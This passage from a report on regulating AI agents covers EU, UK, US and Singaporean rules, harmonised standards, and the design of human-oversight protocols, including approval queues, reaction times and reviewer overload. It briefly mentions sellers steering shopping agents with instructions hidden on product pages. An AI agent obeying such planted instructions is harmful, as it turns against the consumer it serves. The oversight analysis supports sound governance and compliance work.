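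Legal 500 uses the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending to show why product changes matter. If an update lets the assistant recommend loans, its provider may need FCA authorisation as a credit broker, even though the product's overall purpose is much the same. A contract that lets the supplier add functions at will can therefore change the legal position of the business that uses the agent, without any decision by that business.

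The ICO has gone furthest of the four in describing controls. When it opened a call for evidence in October 2026, it suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose, permissions and capabilities, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk. It also doubts that one explanation at the start is always enough, because an agent may use new data sources and share data with new recipients each time it runs. The ICO thinks it may be necessary to slow users down with further notices and approval steps.

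Malcolm (2026), an ICO executive director, writes in the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance "on an ongoing basis". A privacy assessment done at launch will therefore not be enough for an agent that has since gained access to its users' contacts. The ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

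The European Commission has proposed much more specific rules for agents that buy things. Its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all member states. The proposal is not yet binding, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) described it on 12 November.

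Article 26 would apply to businesses that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose how much it may do alone. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the options:

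- The consumer confirms every contract the agent proposes.
- The consumer confirms only certain contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price.
- The agent concludes contracts without confirmation.

Consumers could change their choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show key information, including the price and the seller's identity. The business would also have to confirm the chosen setting on a durable medium, such as an email the consumer can keep, according to the Czech report *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* from CIOtrends.

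This is a control protocol written into a bill. Suppose a consumer lets a shopping agent buy household goods for up to €40 without asking. The agent may order printer ink for €35, but must ask before ordering a €60 cartridge.

The commercial interests of the agent's provider can override the consumer's setting. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and obtain confirmation. In the example, if the seller had paid for the recommendation, the agent would have to ask before buying the €35 ink, even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy. William Fry concludes that agents funded by subscriptions could act alone, while those funded by commissions would have to ask each time. A shop's own assistant might never be able to buy from the shop's catalogue without confirmation, because the shop always has an interest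 in the sale. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows considers it unclear whether a commission due only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract.

The rule is easy to check, because an authority can set a price limit, let the agent shop and see whether it asks for confirmation. How much the rule protects consumers is less certain, because someone who has to confirm thirty small purchases a month may soon tap "yes" without reading. The option with criteria is better designed to avoid this, since it reserves confirmation for expensive or unusual purchases. Consumers may prefer some control in any case. In a survey that Lewis Silkin cites from a DRCF report, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

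William Fry identifies two important gaps in the proposal. It leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction would depend on which of 27 legal systems applies. It also prohibits interfaces that manipulate consumers but does not mention sellers who manipulate the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. Consumers who confirm each purchase might notice the odd result, but those who have given the agent full autonomy would find out only on delivery.

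Article 26 does not cover financial services, so the bank's savings agent would not need this three-way setting. The rules would not apply to shopping agents until 12 months after the final regulation enters into force.

### GDPR Article 22 and nominal human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, already limits what the recruitment agent may do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention and automatic refusal of credit as examples.

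Three exceptions allow such decisions: when they are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person express their view and contest the decision. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist. A retail chain with 80 applications for a shop job could hardly claim the same need, and its simplest way to comply is to have a recruiter make the decision.

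The recruiter must then actually make the decision. The same guidelines state that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If a recruiter routinely applies the agent's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

The EU Court of Justice took up a related question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained its scoring in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank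 made the decision.

The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank could not give one without knowing how the score worked.

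The judgment matters for human oversight because the Court considered the score's influence in practice, even though someone else formally took the final decision. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems follow similar reasoning, under which human review does not take a ranking tool out of the high-risk group. The judgment does not directly decide how carefully a bank employee has to review a score.

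For the recruitment agent, the judgment makes it risky to rely on a recruiter's signature if recruiters open only the highest-ranked applications. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, whereas the software company probably processes applications on the retail chain's behalf. If so, the chain would remain responsible under the GDPR and could not pass that duty to its supplier.

The Court did not say how much influence counts as strong. The chain could count how often its recruiters depart from the ranking, but a low rate, such as 1%, could mean either that they are rubber-stamping the results or that the agent is usually right. Records of which documents a recruiter opened, and why they agreed or disagreed in difficult cases, would help show which is true.

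A breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the chain with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million, which is higher than the maximum for breaching a deployer's duties under the AI Act. These rules apply now, well before the high-risk duties start.

The UK has written the test into its own statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. A DRCF discussion paper of March 2026 applies the idea to AI agents. It calls for auditable records and for human involvement that goes beyond rubber-stamping, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*. The discussion paper does not represent the regulators' policy.

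### US banking guidance leaves agents out

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on faulty models, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7). It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Under the guidance, banks should keep an inventory of their models, test them before use, compare their estimates with actual outcomes and monitor them over time. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the model and have enough influence to get it changed.

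In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The revised version still covers conventional AI models, such as those using machine learning for credit scoring, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Like other US supervisory guidance, it does not have the force of law.

The exclusion is understandable. A bank can compare a predicted default rate of 3% with the share of borrowers who actually default, but when an agent reads a loan file, requests missing documents and drafts a decision, most of its actions have no single number to check. A bank that uses agents still has a general duty to manage risk safely. Since the guidance gives it no method for testing them, it has to design the tests itself and defend them to its examiner. It could reasonably borrow the idea of effective challenge, which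 does not depend on the type of model.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore, by contrast, has written a framework specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

Under the framework, deployers should limit risks before they start using an agent. They should choose suitable tasks, restrict the agent's tools and data to what those tasks need, and give it an identity so that others can trace its actions. They should then divide responsibility clearly among their own staff and suppliers, and define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, especially one that is irreversible or has serious consequences. For the retail chain, sending a rejection would be an obvious checkpoint.

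The authority recognises that reviewers can start approving out of habit. It asks organisations to train reviewers to spot common failures, and to check regularly whether human oversight still works. Deployers should also test agents before release, introduce them gradually, monitor them afterwards, and tell users what an agent can do and how to use it responsibly.

These steps come closer to a complete control protocol than the FCA's expectations do, but the deployer still has to set the important quantities, such as how many approvals one person can handle in a day. The framework is voluntary, so following it gives a company a sensible structure for its records but no presumption that it complies with any law.

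### How the requirements compare

Only the proposed Digital Fairness Act prescribes the steps an agent must follow before it acts. None of the instruments sets a minimum share of errors that oversight must catch.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What must be monitored | Must a named person be able to intervene? | Record demanded | Method prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA guidance on agents | UK financial firms and their senior managers, under existing rules | Autonomy, risks and controls, in real time and under stress | A senior manager is accountable and must ensure effective oversight, but need not operate the controls personally | Evidence that the firm understands and controls the system | No |
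| DRCF statement and letter | Businesses offering personal agents in the UK, under existing laws | Product changes after launch | No, though the ICO suggests a registered owner for each agent | No specific record, but data protection law requires firms to demonstrate compliance | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 (proposal) | Businesses offering contracting agents to consumers, except in financial services | Whether a contract needs confirmation, including because of a conflict of interest | The consumer, for contracts that need confirmation | The consumer's chosen setting, on a durable medium | Yes, three settings and a rule for conflicts |
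| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide about people by automated means | No specific monitoring, but human involvement must be real | Someone with authority and competence, though the law requires no name | Evidence of compliance under the GDPR's general accountability duty | No |
| US model risk guidance (2026) | No one for agents; for other models it guides banks without binding them | For covered models, performance over time | No | For covered models, an inventory and documentation of tests | Principles only, and none for agents |
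| Singapore's framework | No one, because it is voluntary | The agent's behaviour and the quality of human oversight | Yes, as a recommendation, through assigned responsibilities and approval checkpoints | Traceable actions and documented responsibilities | Recommended steps, without numerical thresholds |

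## How a technical standard comes to count as compliance

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems can prove compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard than by defending each control separately. If the software company in the recruitment example follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its agent meets the requirements the standard covers. Because experts from industry, academia and civil society write these standards, a standard gains this legal effect only after national standards bodies and the Commission have examined it.

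### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission to the European standards organisations. The Commission made its first request for the AI Act, M/593, in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it with M/613 in 2025. The Commission's website lists ten areas for which it has requested standards, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The request clarifies which legal requirements the standards should cover, and the standards organisations' experts work out how to cover them.

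The experts join JTC 21's working groups through their national standards bodies and write the drafts there. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out where a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write any of it. The Commission can also see a draft before the public does. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the work on behalf of employees, reports that the committee finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission before the public enquiry.

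The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned how open this process is. The Commission had told a complainant that JTC 21 shares its minutes only with participants, for data protection and copyright reasons. Openness matters because the EU Court of Justice held in 2016 that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law (*James Elliott Construction*, case C-613/14). A company that sells recruitment software can send an expert to the committee, but applicants rejected by the software depend on organisations such as ETUC to represent them.

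Once a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, and national standards bodies have twelve weeks to vote and comment. For the draft on quality management, the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Companies can use the enquiry to learn what the standard may require, but the text may still change, so a provider that designs its stop function around a draft has to recheck the design later.

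A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure that lets the organisations skip this vote if the enquiry has a positive result. JTC 21 would then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but a justified objection may remain unresolved in the version that companies first use. For example, if several countries pointed out that a draft on oversight set no limit on reviewers' workload, the first edition could still appear without one.

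An adopted standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission first examines whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If so, it adopts a Decision to publish the reference, according to its reply to the Ombudsman. The Journal prints the standard's number and title but not its text, which companies usually have to buy.

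### What the presumption changes

Under Article 40(1) of the Act, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist*, which sets out what the Commission verifies before publication, contains the same limit. Each cited standard has an annex, Annex ZA in the AI standards, that matches the legal requirements the standard covers with the clauses meant to fulfil them. A provider gets no presumption for a requirement missing from the annex, however carefully it follows the rest of the standard.

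For the requirements that a standard covers, the presumption shifts the burden of proof. Normally the software company would have to show that recruiters can effectively oversee its agent. If the company had followed a cited standard on human oversight, the market surveillance authority would have to show that recruiters cannot. The authority could test this by giving competent recruiters the agent's interface and a set of applications with planted errors. If the recruiters followed the instructions and still missed most of the wrong rejections, the authority would have strong evidence to rebut the presumption.

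Article 79 of the Act, on systems that present a risk, lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a possible reason why a system does not comply. Under the EU's general regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. A provider could therefore lose the presumption without changing its product, so it should keep its own test results as well as a list of the clauses it followed.

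In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that standards "are not mandatory" but would make compliance much easier. A provider that uses other methods has to describe them in detail in its technical documentation and defend them if an authority asks. The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, and a data protection authority can still find that the recruiter's involvement was only nominal.

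### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission's review and citation thus took about three months.

A quality management system consists of the policies, procedures and responsibilities through which a company ensures that its products meet the requirements. CEN-CENELEC's public enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, in contrast to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which also considers customers' expectations. An agent that fills vacancies quickly and pleases every retail chain could therefore be of poor quality under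 the draft's definition if it unlawfully rejects older applicants.

The draft corresponds closely to Article 17 of the Act, which lists thirteen elements of a provider's quality management system. It has clauses on regulatory compliance strategy, staff competence, data management, suppliers, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Under another clause, on changes to AI systems, the software company would presumably need a procedure for deciding whether a new language model counts as a substantial modification, and a named person to make that decision.

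Some of the draft's definitions also help in planning compliance evidence. Verification means confirming "through the provision of objective evidence" that a company has met a requirement. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests consulting people who may be affected, testing under real conditions or having independent experts review the controls. The software company could ask older job seekers and people with gaps in their employment history how the agent might treat them unfairly, then test for the problems they describe. A record of that test would be better evidence than a promise of fairness in a policy.

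CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard gives companies a clearer route to conformity with Article 17. Other standards are meant to cover Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. A provider can therefore follow every clause of EN 18286 and still have no presumption that people can effectively oversee its agent under Article 14. Its quality management system may include a well-documented procedure for testing oversight, but the result of the test can still be poor.

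The standard also may not give a presumption even for Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section ends with Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. A recital in the European Commission's standardisation request also links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption for its quality management system.

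Against this reading, the Commission requested, assessed and cited the standard for the AI Act, which would have made little sense if the citation had no effect. Smith says the draft is intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The legislators appear to agree, since recital 21 of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026) refers to cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", and the duties in Section 3 are obligations. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot replace its wording. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 for Article 17, but a provider in a serious dispute should be able to prove its compliance without the presumption.

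The European Union's Omnibus requires quality management to be proportionate to the size of the company, in particular for small and medium-sized companies and those just above that size. These companies must still maintain the necessary rigour and level of protection. In a software company with 30 employees, one person could reasonably handle both supplier checks and incident reports, but the company could not drop either task.

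### The drafts on risk, logging, oversight and cybersecurity

By early December 2026, the four other standards that matter most for control protocols had all reached public enquiry, but there was no sign that CEN and CENELEC had adopted any of them. The "prEN" in their numbers marks a draft European standard.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to the national members in May. Comments were open in Germany until 11 November, according to the German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), entered the enquiry on 28 May. DIN's catalogue entry for the human oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October as the deadline for comments. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comments in Lithuania until 14 July.

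| Subject | Standard or draft | Main article of the Act | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | In enquiry from 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
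| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Lithuanian comment period ended on 14 July 2026 |

The Commission cited EN 18286 almost nine months after the enquiry into it ended, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. At the same pace, counting from the German deadlines, the Commission would cite the oversight standard around the end of June 2027 and the risk management standard in early August. If the logging standard appears on its planned date and the Commission again takes three months, it would cite that standard at the end of August. Providers would then have between three and five months to apply the final texts before the high-risk duties for recruitment start on 2 December 2027.

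A draft that draws few objections could move faster than estimated, while a negative assessment by the Commission could add many months. The standards also depend on one another. Anyone who claims to follow the logging draft must also follow parts of the risk management draft and of EN 18286. The logging draft also takes its definition of harm from the risk management draft. If that definition changes, JTC 21 may have to revise the logging standard, and providers may have to record different events.

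The software company can't realistically wait for the final texts, so it could design its controls around the drafts now and list the decisions that depend on them, to check when a final version appears. Until the Commission cites the standard on human oversight, the company has to prove compliance with Article 14 through its own tests and documents.

### Why deployers cannot yet earn a presumption

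The retail chain is in a weaker position than the software company. Article 26, in Section 3, requires it to assign competent overseers, follow the instructions for use and monitor the agent, but the presumption in Article 40(1) covers the requirements for high-risk AI systems in Section 2. Even if the Commission cited every standard now in draft, the chain would have a presumption of conformity for the product it bought, but not for how its recruiters use it.

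The Omnibus has added a sentence to Article 40(2) requiring the Commission to request standards or similar documents that facilitate "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 of the Act and with the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Because Section 3 includes Article 26, the sentence could be read to mean that a standard for deployers is coming.

This reading probably goes too far. The new sentence specifies what the Commission should request, but it does not change Article 40(1), which creates the presumption. According to recital 21, the purpose is to help businesses that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law, such as manufacturers of medical devices with built-in AI. The legislators wanted to spare them duplicate tests and documents. A retail chain that uses recruitment software does not have this problem. The new documents should also build on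 harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, so most of these documents will have to wait for the drafts described above.

The wording leaves room for standards on deployers' duties, because the legislators chose to refer to the whole of Section 3 rather than only to providers. A later request might include, for example, the duties of hospitals that use AI in medical devices. Someone would still have to write such a standard, and the Commission would have to assess and cite it. A court might then have to decide whether Article 40(1) allows a presumption for it at all. For now, no deployer can earn a presumption of conformity with Article 26. EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, and the logging draft is intended primarily for those that place them on the market or put them into service.

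The retail chain can still benefit indirectly, because the software company must sign an EU declaration of conformity that lists the harmonised standards it relies on. The chain should ask for this list before it buys the agent and compare it with the Annex ZA of each standard. If the declaration names only EN 18286, the chain learns something about how the company manages quality but little about whether a recruiter can stop the agent. The chain also needs separate evidence that it meets its own duties, such as the results of recruiters' training tests and records of the cases they corrected.

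Financial institutions have a partial alternative under Article 26(5). Those subject to EU financial rules on internal governance fulfil their duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with those rules. In one respect this is stronger than a presumption, because an authority would have to show that the institution broke the financial rules, not merely that it could have monitored the system better.

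The provision covers only monitoring. The bank must still assign competent people to oversee the system, and it would be wise to treat the duties to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents as separate from monitoring, although they are in the same paragraph. A UK bank cannot rely on the provision by meeting the FCA's expectations, because Article 26(5) refers to EU law. The provision gives a bank legal certainty, but general governance rules do not specify how to detect that an agent's scores have drifted, so the bank still has to develop a method.

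### Common specifications and outside assessment

Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if, for example, the standards organisations reject its request for a standard, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if no suitable harmonised standard has been published in the Official Journal or is expected there within a reasonable period. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption as with a harmonised standard. One that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

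The Ombudsman has asked whether the Commission would consider replacing deficient standards with common specifications. Common specifications could close a gap quickly, but the Commission would have to find the technical expertise that JTC 21 has assembled since 2021. They would not help the retail chain either, because for high-risk systems Article 41 also refers only to the requirements in Section 2.

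The Omnibus has added a paragraph to Article 42 under which a high-risk system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. This would spare the software company a second set of security tests if its agent falls under both laws, but it has no effect on the human oversight requirements.

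Under Article 43, the software company may assess its own agent whether or not it applies harmonised standards. The provider of a biometric system may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

Article 43 has contained a similar condition for AI in regulated products since 2024, and the Omnibus kept it. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. So if only the standard on human oversight were missing, a manufacturer that relied on this option would still have to hire an outside assessor.

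An outside assessment gives a buyer an independent opinion. But without a standard that defines how well oversight has to work, the assessor, like the provider, must decide what counts as effective, and two assessors may decide differently.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the recruitment agent, can sign a voluntary code of practice that the Commission has endorsed. The Act allows them to use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but the code gives them no presumption of conformity. When comparing the code with harmonised standards, the Commission describes this presumption as unique to the standards, although under Article 41 common specifications provide it too.

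The Omnibus has reduced the legal weight a code can acquire. Previously, the Commission could approve a code for general-purpose models and give it general validity throughout the EU. The new Article 56(6) omits this power and requires the Commission to assess the code's adequacy and publish the result.

One part of the code deals with oversight inside the company that develops the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains its Commitment 8, under which developers divide responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, into four roles:

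- Risk oversight
- Risk ownership
- Support and monitoring
- Risk assurance

Developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study identifies the allocation of roles as the area most in need of clarification, so it includes a detailed checklist. A retail chain could borrow this structure. For instance, someone besides the manager who owns the recruitment agent's risks should also check whether its controls work. But the model developer's signing of the code is not evidence that the agent complies with Article 14, because the code covers the model, while the software company designs the agent's interface, permissions and stop function.

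### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both developers and users of AI can have a certification body audit them against it. It therefore appeals to deployers such as the retail chain, which have no harmonised standard of their own.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to the Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a new European standard, EN 18286. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation largely sets its own objectives for AI and chooses controls to suit them, whereas under EN 18286 the law sets the objective.

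The certificate also covers the organisation's management rather than a particular AI system. An auditor might confirm that the retail chain has a procedure for checking rejections, trains its recruiters and reviews the procedure every year, even if the recruiters miss half of the agent's mistakes. An authority may accept the certificate as a sign that the chain takes its duties seriously, but it would still need other evidence that oversight works.

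A provider that is already certified can reuse much of its work. An annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 compares the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. The software company could use this comparison to see which procedures it can keep, and then add what else the AI Act requires, such as reporting serious incidents to authorities within the legal deadlines.

### The NIST framework and US state laws

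The US has no equivalent to the presumption in Article 40, but some state legislators have let companies use voluntary frameworks in their defence. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify companies, so a company that claims to follow the framework has to document this itself.

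The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intents, including the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It can also have a defence if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others.

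This defence creates a different incentive from the European presumption. A European provider benefits from following a standard even if it never finds a fault in its product, whereas a company in Texas has to find the violation itself. If the retail chain operated there, its most useful record would be a dated internal review that found the problem, along with proof that it was following the framework at the time. A framework document would help little if nobody had used it for a review.

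Colorado's AI law of 2024 contained a similar defence for companies that discovered and corrected a violation. The defence named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so certification could have had a direct legal benefit. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. A company should confirm that the defence is still in the statute before paying for a certificate on that basis.

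## How an oversight protocol is designed under the draft European standard

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, describes how a provider can turn Article 14 into a working procedure. CEN and CENELEC have not yet adopted it, and only its table of contents is freely available. The full draft costs at least €105.20 from the German standards institute, although the British institute's comment page links to it. The table of contents lists the topics in order, but not what a provider must do under each one.

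CEN-CENELEC intends the draft mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the recruitment example, the software company would follow the procedure, and the retail chain would carry out the measures it leaves to deployers.

A guideline on Article 14 from Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), contains more practical detail. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox pilot, in which companies, experts and authorities worked together on the Act's requirements. Its two running examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes social aid for families. The guideline is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus.

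International standards bodies are working on a similar document, ISO/IEC 42105, which Langer and colleagues mention alongside the European framework as a future guide to compliance testing. DIN's catalogue entry, *Information technology* (2025), lists its title as "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", which suggests recommendations rather than requirements. The German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

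Companies looking for the European oversight standard can easily find the wrong document, because sources place human oversight in different parts of the framework. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, still placed it in Part 1, together with logging and transparency. AESIA also places it there. In March, the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) registered Part 3 as covering transparency and human oversight, but the draft published in August has only human oversight in its title. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft of May 2026 still refers readers to Part 1. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a technical report that should help by explaining how the standards fit together.

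### Risk scenarios and reaction times

The procedure in CEN-CENELEC's table of contents begins with risk scenarios. For the recruitment agent, one scenario might start with a language model that undervalues informal work experience. A woman who worked in her parents' shop for five years applies, the agent gives her a low score, and a rejection goes out before anyone reads her application. Another might start with hurried recruiters who interview only the top five candidates.

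The software company needs to consider both. Under CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, foreseeable misuse can be unintentional, and risk is defined by the probability and severity of harm. The hurried recruiters may be the greater risk, because they could overlook good candidates for every vacancy, even when the agent works as intended.

The next heading is "Reaction timeframe". In practice, the company has to find out how long after an error someone can still prevent the harm, and compare this with the time people need to react. The time they need is the sum of four parts:

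time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a program checks the agent's rejection rate once an hour, so it may detect a jump up to 60 minutes late. If the manager sees the alert within 30 minutes, spends 20 minutes looking at cases and needs one minute to pause the emails, up to 111 minutes pass between the jump and the pause. An agent that sends its emails immediately will have done the harm by then. If the emails are held for an eight-hour working day, the manager has about six hours to spare.

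The calculation has to include nights and weekends. If the jump happens at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody is on duty until 9 a.m. on Monday, the reaction takes at least 63 hours. A 24-hour delay would end on Saturday evening, before anyone had looked at a case, so the software company should count the delay in working days.

### Choosing a measure

The draft has three categories of measures. A person can check what the system has done (retrospective review), respond when software raises an alarm (alert-triggered intervention), or watch the system while it works (continuous monitoring).

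The reaction time largely determines which of these is suitable. A recruiter can correct a ranking days later, as long as interview slots remain, so retrospective review may be enough. An alert is better for patterns that are not visible in a single case, such as a sudden jump in rejections, but it requires a program that can detect them without raising too many false alarms. Continuous monitoring allows the fastest reaction but takes the most staff time. The retail chain might reserve it for the first day after the software company replaces the language model. In its insulin pump example, AESIA also notes that training and evaluation need special attention when a new version is introduced.

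AESIA is more sceptical of retrospective review. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who checks automated actions afterwards and can reverse them. For high-risk systems it usually recommends approval in advance, even if there are many actions, because the effects on people's fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In the social aid example, an official confirms the amount for each family, partly because the decision isn't urgent.

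None of the draft's three category headings mentions approval in advance, but a queue can come close to it. For example, when an agent decides to reject an applicant, the system can hold the rejection email while a recruiter reviews the decision, so the recruiter can change it before it affects anyone.

The software company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a case in time. If the queue sends the rejection email when the review window closes, the applicant is rejected just as if a recruiter had agreed. Those rejections would probably count as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Keeping the email in the queue and alerting a manager is safer. The applicant may wait longer for an answer, but that is usually less harmful than a wrongful rejection.

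### Overload and conflicting tasks

A review window only helps if recruiters have time to review. Suppose the chain receives 3,000 applications a week and the agent proposes to reject 60% of them, or 360 per working day. At three minutes each, reviewing these takes 18 hours of work a day. If no recruiter reviews for more than five hours a day, the chain needs four recruiters, who can together review up to 400 cases a day.

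Before Christmas the number of applications might double. The same four recruiters would then have 720 cases a day and 100 seconds for each. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC places the heading "Overload and conflict" under risk management, along with the reaction timeframe and the selection of measures. That placement is sensible, because the provider can build in a limit. For example, the agent could stop proposing rejections once 400 are waiting. Recruiters would then keep their three minutes per case, and the chain would have to hire help or accept delays.

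The heading does not specify a kind of conflict, but for recruiters the most likely one is between reviewing carefully and filling vacancies quickly. A recruiter whose bonus depends on the number of jobs filled has little reason to open the twentieth low-ranked application. The manager on duty may have a similar problem if an alert arrives while she is running a busy shop. The protocol should therefore name a deputy and state which task comes first.

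These arrangements become outdated when people leave or change jobs. The draft has a separate heading for reviewing oversight assignments, and the chain could review them every three months and whenever a named person leaves.

### When nobody can react in time

Some systems act too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. The bank's savings agent from the earlier example might try to move money for 50,000 customers within an hour. A manager who needs 15 minutes to react would stop it only after roughly 12,500 transfers.

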